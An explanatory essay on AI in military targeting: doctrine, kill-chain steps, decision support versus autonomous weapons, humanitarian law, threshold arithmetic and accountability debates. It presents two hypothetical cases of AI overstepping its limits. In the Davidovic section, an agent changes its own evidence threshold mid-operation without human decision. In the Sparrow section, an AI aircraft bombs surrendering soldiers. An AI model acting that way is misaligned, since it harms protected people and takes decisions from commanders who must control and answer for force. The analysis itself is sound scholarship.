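# Human judgement and AI in military targeting: the line between analysis and the decision to strike

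## How is a military attack decided, and where does AI enter?

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, picks the means, carries out the attack and checks the result. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers, weapon operators and commanders all take part. Over the past decade, armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks possible targets, condenses intelligence reports or steers a munition onto a moving object. Most governments hold that a person must decide whether to use lethal force. What this requirement means in practice depends on where in the process the decisions are made, and many are made long before anyone fires.

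In NATO's shared targeting manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a target can be a building, a person, a vehicle, an organisation or something virtual, and the response to it need not be lethal. Calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and staff must carry out a legal assessment before any engagement.

### Levels of command and the lists between them

At the highest level, NATO's member governments approve broad "target sets", such as an enemy's air defences, through the North Atlantic Council. At the operational level, the commander of a joint task force plans and directs the campaign, deciding what it should achieve and which targets come first. The commander might decide, for example, to attack the enemy's rocket artillery this week, before its fuel depots. At the tactical level, air, land and sea commands and their units turn the plan into missions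 and decide on single engagements, such as firing at a particular truck.

Target lists connect the levels of command. Nations and subordinate commands propose candidates, and analysts build a file on each. A validation board, which the task force commander or a delegate chairs, then checks every candidate against the commander's aims, the law, the credibility of the sources and the rules of engagement (orders on when forces may use force). Candidates that pass go onto the joint target list. Staff then work out which weapons could do the job and what harm civilians might suffer, and the commander approves a shorter list in order of priority, which serves as a formal order to engage. A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals and churches, and especially sensitive targets go up to NATO's strategic level or to national capitals. A member state can also withhold its own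 aircraft from a strike that the alliance has approved.

A strike rarely comes from a single decision. A commander may sign a target list and never see the targets again, and the pilot who releases the bomb may have had no say in choosing them.

### Planned and sudden targets

Armed forces distinguish "deliberate" targeting, for which there is time to plan, from "dynamic" targeting, for targets that appear or change too late to be included in the plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021), planners usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to targets for one day of operations, and about five such orders are in progress at any time: one being assessed, one being carried out and three at different stages of preparation. When a target appears suddenly, there may be only minutes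 for the whole process.

The distinction is about time and has little to do with whether the target moves. Planners can schedule an attack on most mobile targets, and a fixed building can become urgent when a commander enters it. What NATO calls on-call targets fall in between. Staff prepare the attack in advance without knowing when the target will appear, then carry it out by the fast procedure.

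The U.S. Air Force maintains that the steps have the same substance at either speed, but it acknowledges that haste adds risks. Staff may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, the nearest aircraft may carry the wrong munition, and less coordination raises the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops. For some time-sensitive targets, NATO lets the task force commander accept a higher level of risk, though still within the law. AI is attractive in these cases because it saves time, but people also have the least time to check its output.

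Some fighting falls outside both procedures. A soldier who returns fire is acting in self-defence or close combat, and no board validates the target.

### The steps of an attack

American and NATO forces use a sequence known as the kill chain for targets that appear suddenly and for much other tactical work. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and NATO adds one for exploiting the results. The steps overlap in practice, and an armed drone may complete several within moments.

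**Find.** Sensor operators and analysts look for signs of what the commander has told them to find. They decide only whether something deserves a closer look. AI is well suited to this, because drones and satellites collect more imagery than analysts can watch. Detection software marks objects that resemble launchers or tanks, and language models can condense hundreds of reports into a page. Software can also score people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes systems that generate target lists by correlation, so that a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects becomes a suspect too. Software can score buildings similarly, by who visits them and which phones are active inside. Any single mark on a screen seems to matter little,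 but the ranking shapes what analysts see, and an object far down the list may get no human attention.

In the **fix** step, staff establish what the object is and exactly where it is. They point more sensors at it, and an officer may have to decide whether to pull a drone off another job. The standard is "positive identification", which NATO describes as reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective, judged by its function as well as its location. AI can help with fusion, in which software lines up radar returns, radio intercepts and images and works out whether they all come from one object. Function is harder to establish than location because it often cannot be observed directly, and the U.S. Air Force concedes that working it out can involve speculation.

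**Track.** Operators keep the object in view and watch who comes and goes, so that the identification remains valid and they notice any civilians nearby. If they lose the object, they must fix it again, and perhaps find it again. Tracking software can follow a vehicle from one camera to the next, or alert operators when a particular phone reaches a particular address. Analysts also play recordings backwards to see where a vehicle came from, which American forces found especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan.

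Most of the legal checks and approvals happen in the **select** step, which can take the longest. Staff check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, and match a weapon and an aircraft to the target. Then someone with "target engagement authority" approves or refuses the attack. Who holds this authority depends on the kind of target, the risk and the expected civilian harm. In an American air operation, the joint force commander may keep it or pass it to the air commander, who may pass it on to the chief of the combat operations division.

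AI can propose which weapon to use on a target, predict the damage and set out alternatives. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, trained on texts including military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help choose a munition to destroy a target. They also cite proposals to protect civilians by using AI to map critical infrastructure, so that damage estimates account for it. Damage estimates predate machine learning, and NATO already has a rule that the method used to make them is there "to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander".

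**Engage.** The weapon's operator receives the order, and someone confirms once more that the target is hostile. In planned missions, the pilot or operator normally holds the engagement authority by this point, within the limits set in the order. The paper *Stop Saying “AI”* (February 2026) uses "last mile targeting" for a modest form of autonomy in which software guides a weapon that has lost its connection to the operator. For example, a person chooses a tank on a screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone flies the remaining distance by tracking the tank's image. Once the link is cut, the person who chose the target can no longer call off the attack.

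**Assess.** Analysts judge whether the attack had the intended effect, record harm to civilians and recommend a second strike if they think one necessary. Software can compare images taken before and after the attack. Mistakenly reporting that a destroyed launcher is intact may lead to another missile strike on the same site.

AI is less useful at the start, when commanders set the aims. Blanchard and Bruun regard meaningful AI support for those higher decisions as more an aspiration than a reality so far, although wargaming software may influence those decisions indirectly.

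### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Most of the software used in these steps consists of AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and give people information, rankings or recommendations but do not themselves use force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person confirming each attack. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

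A person using a decision-support system decides whether to strike a specific target, such as a particular truck. With an autonomous weapon, the user decides only on a type of target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon then strikes whatever its sensors match to that type. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will therefore probably not know whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

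Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian car as a military one will attack it unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. How well this protects civilians depends on whether people really check the output. A persistent concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

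A weapon system has a human *in* the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human *on* the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. The same hardware can work either way, as Blanchard and Bruun show with the American Patriot air-defence missile: in manual mode an operator decides whether to engage the selected target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 by the online law and policy journal Just Security, notes that some newer weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are "semi-autonomous" only because of doctrine and policy. An inspector could not tell from the weapon alone which category it belonged to.

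No legally binding definition of autonomous weapons exists. U.S. definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not cover systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal stems from a dispute about whether analysis can be separated from the decision to attack at all.

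### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever the technology. Three duties matter most in an attack.

*Distinction* means that attackers must tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

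*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that an explosion would kill two people, but the law has no formula for converting two deaths into an amount of military advantage.

*Precaution* is a duty to take care before and during an attack. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. "Feasible" means practicable with the information reasonably available at the time.

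When it is doubtful whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose, NATO tells commanders to presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation, stating that it recognises no such presumption in customary law and fears that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. This matters in practice for software because somebody has to decide what happens to an object that a program rates as 60 per cent likely to be a launcher.

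*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, applies the three duties to autonomous weapons. The service does not consider such weapons unlawful in principle. Users can make some of the required assessments in advance, but the service sees legal and ethical difficulties with assessments that depend on the situation at the moment of attack.

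Another check comes years before a strike, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the state to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A review can establish that a missile is accurate enough to aim at a military target, but not whether a particular strike is proportionate. Decision-support software is harder to review this way, because states may disagree on whether a program that ranks targets is a "means or method of warfare", and because an update can change the program's behaviour after the review.

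### A launcher beside a house

In a hypothetical case, rockets have hit a supply depot, and a drone crew is searching the countryside they were fired from.

Without AI, the search takes most of an hour before an analyst notices and reports a long truck under netting, a few metres from a farmhouse with washing on the line. The duty officer diverts a second drone. One imagery analyst sees launch tubes, but another thinks the truck could be a rig for drilling wells. Under NATO's presumption, the truck counts as civilian while that doubt lasts. Then an intercepted radio message indicates that a rocket crew is at the farm, and a lower camera angle shows the tubes. The drone crew has also counted five people going in and out of the house, two of them children.

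The legal adviser tells the commander that the launcher is a military objective and the house is not, even though they are close together. The analyst who estimates civilian harm reports that the bomb on the nearest aircraft would probably bring down the wall of the house. A smaller missile, fired from the other side, would send most of its fragments into the field. The commander could also wait, and the truck may then drive off and be easier to hit safely on the road, or it may fire again first. Warning the family would also warn the crew. The commander chooses the smaller missile, on condition that nobody is in the yard. A child comes out, so the pilot holds off. Twenty minutes later the truck moves away, and the pilot hits it on an empty track. Analysts confirm from the secondary explosions that it was carrying rockets.

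AI can be added at each step. Suppose the search area holds 5,000 trucks, of which 10 are launchers, and the detection software detects nine in ten launchers but wrongly marks one in a hundred ordinary trucks. It will mark 9 launchers and about 50 harmless trucks. The software classifies about 99 per cent of all the trucks correctly, but only about 15 per cent of those it marks are launchers. It is still valuable because it narrows 5,000 trucks to 59 in a few minutes.

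Fusion greatly improves the odds. If a radar with the same error rates checks those 59 trucks, on average about 8 launchers and half a harmless truck remain, so a truck marked by both sensors is a launcher about 94 per cent of the time. That figure assumes the sensors' errors are unrelated. A drilling rig has a long tube on a heavy chassis, so the camera and the radar may both misidentify it as a launcher. If they always do, the second check adds no protection against drilling rigs, but the screen still shows 94 per cent.

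Tracking software counts three people outside. It misses a grandmother who never leaves the kitchen. A human observer might have missed her too, but a thermal sensor might have shown that the back room was occupied. For the select step, the program gives the commander three weapons, ranked by speed and predicted damage. It lists waiting for the truck to leave only if its designers included that option. Work that took over an hour now takes six minutes. The commander could use the time saved on the drilling-rig question, but pressure from her superiors will probably push her to use it on the next eight targets.

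She approves the small missile, so there is a human in the loop. Ten seconds before impact the enemy jams the link, the seeker keeps its lock on the truck, and the child comes out of the house. In the first version the pilot could still hold off at that point, but with the link jammed nobody can stop this missile.

Suppose instead that she had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target, programmed to attack any launcher within ten kilometres over the next two hours. She would have weighed the likely civilian harm in advance for the whole area, using maps and averages, and no one would have weighed it for this house.

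After the strike, software compares the images and reports the launcher destroyed, but a burnt-out drilling rig would look much the same from above. If nobody visits the site, the strike enters the records as a correct identification, and engineers may use it to train the next version of the detector.

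## Can data analysis be separated from the choice of targets?

Armed forces that use AI in targeting usually describe its role as analysis, meaning that the software sorts information and a person chooses what to attack. In the farmhouse case, that description fits the commander's approval of the missile, but it fits the detector's filtering less well. The detector left 4,941 trucks unmarked, including one that was a launcher, so they never appeared on her screen.

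Data analysis can be clearly separated from the choice of targets in some systems but not in others. Most descriptions draw the line by the kind of output a system produces, which is a poor guide. It matters more whether the user can see what an output is based on and can get a different one, but this test leaves out choices that people made before the user started using the system.

### Five tests for the line

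People usually separate analysis from the choice of targets by the kind of output the software produces. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish software that indicates (flags a vehicle in a video), predicts (forecasts where a column of tanks will be tomorrow) or recommends (proposes a target or a weapon). Software that sends an order straight to a weapon is no longer supporting a decision. *Stop Saying “AI”* also discusses intelligence processing separately from target nomination, because each has its own problems. Most people would agree that information is not a decision and that an order is, so the dispute is about rankings and recommendations. But a designer can turn one kind of output into another without changing the underlying calculation. For example, "Launcher, 94 per cent" is information. Sorting the launchers by that figure produces a ranking, and adding a "nominate" button beside the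 top entry produces something close to a recommendation.

A planning tool that leads a task force commander to attack rocket artillery before fuel depots affects hundreds of strikes, while a tracker on one drone affects one. A test based on level of command would wrongly treat the planning tool as harmless because people use it far from the trigger. The level of command shows who is responsible and how far an error can spread, but not whether a person really made the choice.

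The time between a system's output and a strike matters because nobody can check a target properly in ten seconds. But time alone is not enough. A name can sit on a list for three weeks without anybody looking at it again, and by then the person may have moved house or stopped fighting. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) asks armed forces to maintain "tactical patience". In practice this may mean slowing down on purpose at certain points to give people time to deliberate.

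A stricter test is whether the user can see the underlying evidence, such as an image or intercepted message and its date. The ICRC wants interfaces to show how inputs led to an output, how much weight each dataset had and how current it was, without overwhelming the user. These aims conflict once a list has hundreds of entries. The user can also inspect only what the system collected and kept.

The remaining test is whether the user can get a different answer by changing a setting, removing a doubtful source or asking what the software left out. The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge the output. The data company Palantir advertises a similar ability for MetaConstellation, its platform for merging satellite, radar and other data. Palantir says users can set their own alert rules and question the system in plain language, but *Stop Saying "AI"* cautions that journalists often repeat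 the company's marketing without scrutiny. Office routine matters as much as software. An officer who must give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one, will probably reject fewer.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests to four kinds of software in typical use.

| | Kind of output | Level of command | Time before a strike | Can the user see the evidence? | Can the user get a different answer? |
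|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | Information | Mostly tactical | Minutes to days | Yes for marked objects, rarely for unmarked ones | By lowering the threshold or searching by hand |
| Ranked target list | Ranking | Tactical or operational | Minutes to weeks | Often only a score | Only if the user can change the weights |
| Weapon-target matching | Recommendation | Mostly tactical | Seconds to hours | Largely: ranges, stocks and blast estimates | Yes, among the options the designers included |
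| Language model drafting courses of action | Recommendation | Mostly operational | Days or weeks | The sources perhaps, the reasoning less surely | Very easily |

The image detector looks most like pure analysis, and for tanks it nearly is, since an analyst can look at the picture and see whether a tank is there. Analysis is harder to separate from the choice of targets when something is military only because of how people use it. The ICRC blog post *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for temporary command centres. If its training data reflects too little of local religious practice, it may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity. Labelling a building a "command centre" goes beyond describing an object and comes close to a legal finding that the building is a military objective. Such findings require judgement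 in context that no formula can fully replace, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

In a ranked target list, the choice of targets depends on how the score weights each factor. If the score gives points for how easily aircraft can reach a target, the list will favour people who stay in one known place, such as a family home. The order matters little if a force can strike everything on the list, but if it has 400 names and can carry out only ten attacks, whoever set the weights has largely chosen which ten to attack.

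Weapon-target matching starts after someone has chosen the targets, but it still influences how many civilians will die, which the duties of precaution and proportionality address. A program described as a tool for choosing weapons can also end up selecting targets. For example, if it assigns ten aircraft to one target each from a list of forty approved targets, so as to cause the most expected damage, it selects which ten are struck.

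A language model that drafts courses of action is the easiest of the four to refuse, because the staff have days to check its drafts and can write their own. But being able to get a different plan easily proves little, because the model may produce one when someone simply asks again, with no new evidence. The explanation it gives for a plan may not describe how it arrived at it. And if all three drafts involve an attack this week, the staff may discuss which attack to make and never discuss waiting.

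### Who sets the threshold?

All of these tests assess the user, but some of the most important choices are made earlier. In a hypothetical example, an intelligence service watches 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. A program scores each person from phone contacts and movements, and somebody must choose the score above which a name goes on the target list. With a strict threshold, the program finds 60 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the civilians. Loosening the threshold raises those figures to 90 per cent and 3 per cent.

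| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Civilians listed | 490 | 2,940 |
| Names on the list | 1,690 | 4,740 |
| Civilians as a share of the list | 29% | 62% |
| Fighters missed | 800 | 200 |

Going from strict to loose adds 600 fighters and 2,450 civilians, about four civilians for every extra fighter. The data cannot show whether that is worth it.

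Let *B* be the benefit of listing a fighter rather than missing him, and *C* the harm of listing a civilian. If someone is a fighter with probability *p*, listing that person has positive expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). So the right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a fighter compared with listing a civilian. The philosophy paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes this point about decision thresholds in general and calls them value-laden for that reason.

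Doctors make the same trade-off openly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes a model that estimates whether a tumour is malignant, for which specialists often recommend a threshold of 10 per cent. At that threshold, surgeons accept up to nine advanced operations on patients with benign tumours for each one on a patient with cancer. In the targeting example, the loose threshold is better than the strict one only if 600*B* is greater than 2,450*C*, which means the harm of listing a civilian must be less than a quarter of the benefit of listing a fighter. An officer who loosens the threshold accepts that ratio, though few officers would sign a document that stated it.

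The ratio could still be reasonable if a place on the list leads only to a second look. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. A loose threshold suits a list of people to watch, but a force under pressure may start using the surveillance list as a strike list without tightening the threshold.

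Human review can remove some of the errors, but the threshold affects how long analysts can spend on each name. Suppose they spend ten minutes on each name on the strict list, about 280 hours in all. In the same number of hours, they could spend only about three and a half minutes on each name on the loose list, although far more of its names are wrong. Reviewing a list also cannot identify fighters who were left off it.

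Whoever decides which people to watch has a similar influence. If the force keeps the strict threshold but moves the program to a quieter district, with 500 fighters among 100,000 people, the list will contain 300 fighters and about 500 civilians. The civilian share rises from 29 to 62 per cent, as high as with the loose threshold.

The person who sets the threshold has therefore made part of the targeting decision, by fixing roughly how many civilians the force will consider attacking and how many fighters it will overlook, though not which individuals it will strike. This is a serious problem if an engineer at a contractor chose a default two years earlier, but it is no argument against the software if the commander sets the threshold herself with the figures in front of her. The engineer may have looked only at overall accuracy, which is 98.7 per cent for the strict threshold and 96.9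 per cent for the loose one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that listed nobody would score 98 per cent.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Defenders of the distinction can reply that none of this is new, since commanders have never read all the raw intelligence. Analysts choose which reports to pass on, and a tired analyst also applies a threshold, though an unwritten one. *Stop Saying “AI”* dates computerised decision support to the 1970s, when it consisted mainly of elaborate decision trees. The ICRC itself notes that armed forces already use such tools at every level. In some states, commanders use a computer's estimate of civilian casualties as one source among several when they judge proportionality, and hardly anyone disputes that the decision is theirs.

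Commanders also remain free to refuse, and the law holds them responsible either way. In the ICRC's view, the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. Software even has an advantage over a tired analyst, because a commander can have its threshold written down, tested and changed. On this view, the example of the 100,000 shows only that commanders should set the thresholds.

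This seems right for detectors and damage estimates, where people can inspect the output and test the tool. It is less convincing for whole chains of software. A commander is free to remove a name from the list, but she cannot ask about evidence that she does not know exists. A flaw in a shared program also does more damage than one analyst's blind spot, because it affects every desk that uses the program. The ICRC warns that when several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can spread through the entire planning process.

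### The objection that filters fix the options

Davidovic (2026) develops the objection furthest in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*. She imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the murder weapon. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor, acting in good faith, charges an innocent person. The prosecutor made the final decision and signed the papers, but the mistake happened because the officer left out the video.

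Davidovic concludes from this that, at minimum, human judgement has to be part of the explanation of why a force struck one target and not another. It is not enough that the strike needed someone's signature. She argues that the purpose of the operation and the data about possible targets mainly explain a strike. If software interprets both, the person who approves the strike is reasoning about a selection that someone or something else has made.

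Her criticism is aimed at agents built on language models that merge data from many sensors. A commander might tell such an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent would break the task into steps, send sensors to look, decide which readings to rely on and determine when it had enough evidence to report. It might also use a record that tree shade had changed a vehicle's colour on an earlier occasion, and go ahead with a lower level of confidence. This goes beyond the problem in the example of the 100,000, where somebody had at least chosen the threshold, because the agent could change the threshold during an operation without anyone having decided that it should.

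Davidovic considers two other points, besides the final decision, where humans could exercise judgement. The first is development and testing, before a system enters service, but she thinks judgements made then are too remote to explain a particular strike once the agent has revised its own plan. The second is real-time oversight, which would be better, but the agent would take so many small steps that another AI system would have to check them. The people supervising that system would be judging whether the agent works properly rather than whether the target is right.

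The police officer in her analogy is human, so the argument counts against any staff that withholds evidence, not only one that uses AI. Many legal systems have dealt with this problem by letting the police go on filtering evidence but requiring the prosecution to disclose whatever helps the accused. Targeting software could similarly be required to show the strongest evidence against selecting each proposed target. This would help with a detector or a scoring program. It is much less clear that it would help with an agent that has discarded readings at dozens of steps, because someone would have to work out which of those readings mattered.

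It is also uncertain how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic wrote in April 2026 that there was no public evidence of a language-model agent being central to Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril that she uses as her model. She expects such agents to spread, and cites a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 that calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She accepts that human control can reduce the risks of software that recognises objects. The defence and the objection are therefore largely about different software. The two kinds differ mainly in whether the user can recover what the filter removed, as an analyst using a detector can by going back to the video.

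Davidovic does not think a ban on these agents is realistic. She would rather governments stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it cannot work, and put more into testing and into rules that the language model does not interpret. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) raises the related difficulty that people and networked systems shape a decision in many places, which she calls distributed agency. If that is right, some targeting systems may have no single point at which analysis ends and decision begins, and it would be more useful to ask who is responsible for each filter.

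### What the ICRC accepts and what it rules out

The ICRC accepts the use of decision-support systems provided they support human decision-making and do not hinder or replace it. It thinks they can help to protect civilians, for example by tracking where civilians are, recognising protective emblems or comparing weapons. Its main fear is that a person will launch an attack based solely on the software's output and become a "human rubber stamp". Experiments on over-trust are relevant to how likely that is.

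The ICRC says that an AI output must never be the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that users must check it against all other information reasonably available. That check works only if the other information is independent of the output, and a fused picture from the same platform may not be.

The ICRC also recommends that developers test the system under realistic conditions, including enemy deception and the presence of civilians, and test it again after any change that alters how it works. Users should learn its weaknesses, review its performance after operations and suspend it if problems appear. The ICRC rules out any use of decision-support systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It also rules out using them to generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

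The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapon reviews, goes much further. Its *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (March 2026) calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. Those rules should prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for decisions on life and death, and should let people refuse the use of their personal data in such systems. Ruling out AI as the primary basis is considerably stricter than ruling it out as the sole basis. A commander who receives a name from a program and confirms it with one phone intercept meets the ICRC's condition if nothing else was reasonably available, but might well fail Article 36's. The group argues that AI has so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh this record. It gives no figures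 and relies heavily on events in recent wars, including the use of the Israeli program Lavender.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons do not reach decision support

The law of armed conflict already applies to attacks planned with these systems. Some of its duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That wording covers much of a targeting staff as well as the commander, but it is hard to apply to an engineer who tuned a scoring program before the war began. The law lacks specific rules on how armed forces may build and use such software.

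The gap comes mainly from definitions. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, so a program that only makes recommendations does not count as one. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons therefore excludes decision-support tools, and the Pentagon's directive appears to do the same. This means a manufacturer can take a product out of the category by adding a button for a person to confirm each attack. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the line between the two kinds of system can be unclear in practice, depending on how forces use them.

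A wider definition would not solve the problem by itself, because many of the proposed limits would not suit analysis software. The ICRC wants states to restrict how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it makes, and to confine it to places without civilians. These limits make little sense for a program that sorts phone records in an office and may be meant to tell fighters from civilians in a crowded city. Yet armed forces now use AI mainly at this earlier stage, in planning, targeting and assessing attacks, according to the ICRC blog post *Deciding under algorithms* (2026).

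Legal reviews of new weapons could close part of the gap. The ICRC reads the duty to review as covering software that influences how forces use their weapons, because how weapons are used is part of the "method" of warfare. It wants reviewers to consider automation bias. It also encourages states to review all decision-support systems involved in using force or detaining people, at least as good practice. States that read the duty more narrowly may skip such reviews, and outsiders would rarely know.

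Blanchard and Bruun see three possible courses for governments, and think the similarities and differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of them. One is to add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. These talks have produced much thinking about human control, but they are already in difficulty. In November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the treaty's review conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules even on autonomous weapons alone. Broadening the talks would give opponents more to object to.

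States could instead start a separate process for decision support. The closest so far is a set of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, under a General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) set out recommendations for these exchanges. Article 36 had complained three months earlier that international discussions of military AI were "broadly permissive". The remaining option is to take no specific approach and rely on existing law and each state's own doctrine, roughly as states do now.

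## Must a person judge each use of lethal force?

A person can still judge an attack even if software helped shape the list of targets long before it. Campaigners and some governments want a person to judge every use of lethal force. They argue that otherwise nobody answers for wrongful deaths, that killing without human deliberation violates dignity, and that the law of armed conflict requires a human evaluation. Those who favour delegating the decision reply that machines could be faster than people and less cruel than frightened soldiers.

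Where civilians may come near the target or the enemy may surrender, the arguments give good reason to require that a person judge each attack as it happens, but they do not establish that every attack needs this. In emptier and more predictable settings, a person can judge in advance by setting tight limits on the weapon, provided someone understands what it will do within them.

### Who answers for a machine's crime?

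In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft does it.

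Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this as the least respect due to an enemy, and adds that courts could not punish war crimes without it. He then rules out the programmers, the commander and the machine as the responsible party. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and if it learns from experience, they cannot foresee everything it will do. The commander sent the weapon but did not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them, and whom their commanders do not fully control. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair to the officer who takes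 the blame or, if nobody does, to the dead.

Armed forces that want such weapons reply that the commander answers for deploying them. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if it does. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons but thinks it fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, acting on something like beliefs and desires. But a munition that compares camera images with a stored target profile has no aims of its own that could displace the commander's responsibility. If its behaviour is hard to predict, releasing it near civilians is reckless, and a court can fairly punish the commander for that. Schieman, a philosopher who calls the responsibility gap "alleged", grants that in an obvious sense humans will bear responsibility for what lethal robots do.

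The reply is weaker in criminal law. The UN human rights expert Christof Heyns (2013) points out in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that commanders are responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known it was coming and failed to act. A commander who used a tested weapon as the manual prescribed could hardly have known that it would go wrong. Suing the manufacturer is not much help to victims either, because they would usually have to sue in a foreign country and often lack the money.

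As remedies, Heyns suggests that states could assign responsibility before each use, fit the weapons with recorders, and review the footage after every lethal use. Since riflemen carry no such recorders, these records would lend some support to Müller's claim in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that autonomous weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

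Even a careful commander cannot foresee every error. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. The size of this responsibility gap therefore depends on how often unforeseeable errors happen, which testing can partly reveal. His argument is strong against a machine that forms its own aims, but much weaker against a weapon with a narrow task and a known error rate.

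Requiring human approval would not by itself ensure that someone can be held responsible for a wrongful strike. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the software marks a friendly aircraft as hostile and the pilot fires, it is not clear that the pilot is to blame.

### Is it wrong to kill without deliberation?

Heyns asks whether letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong even if they obey the law and save lives on average. He believes a human must make the decision and take moral responsibility for each life lost, whether an enemy soldier's or a civilian's. If he is right, no level of technical performance could justify leaving that decision to a machine. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the UN Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

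The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that authority to kill passes down the chain of command from one responsible human to another, and each must oversee the next. He argues that nobody can delegate this authority to a machine because a machine is not a responsible agent. He wants a treaty to require an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points.

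Artillery is the obvious counterexample, because a gunner who shells a map square knows nothing about the individuals in it, yet few people think that artillery violates their dignity in a way that rifles do not. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), takes seriously the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings, but objects that the weapons fail to express respect for enemy fighters. A reply also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls this difference from accepted weapons illusory.

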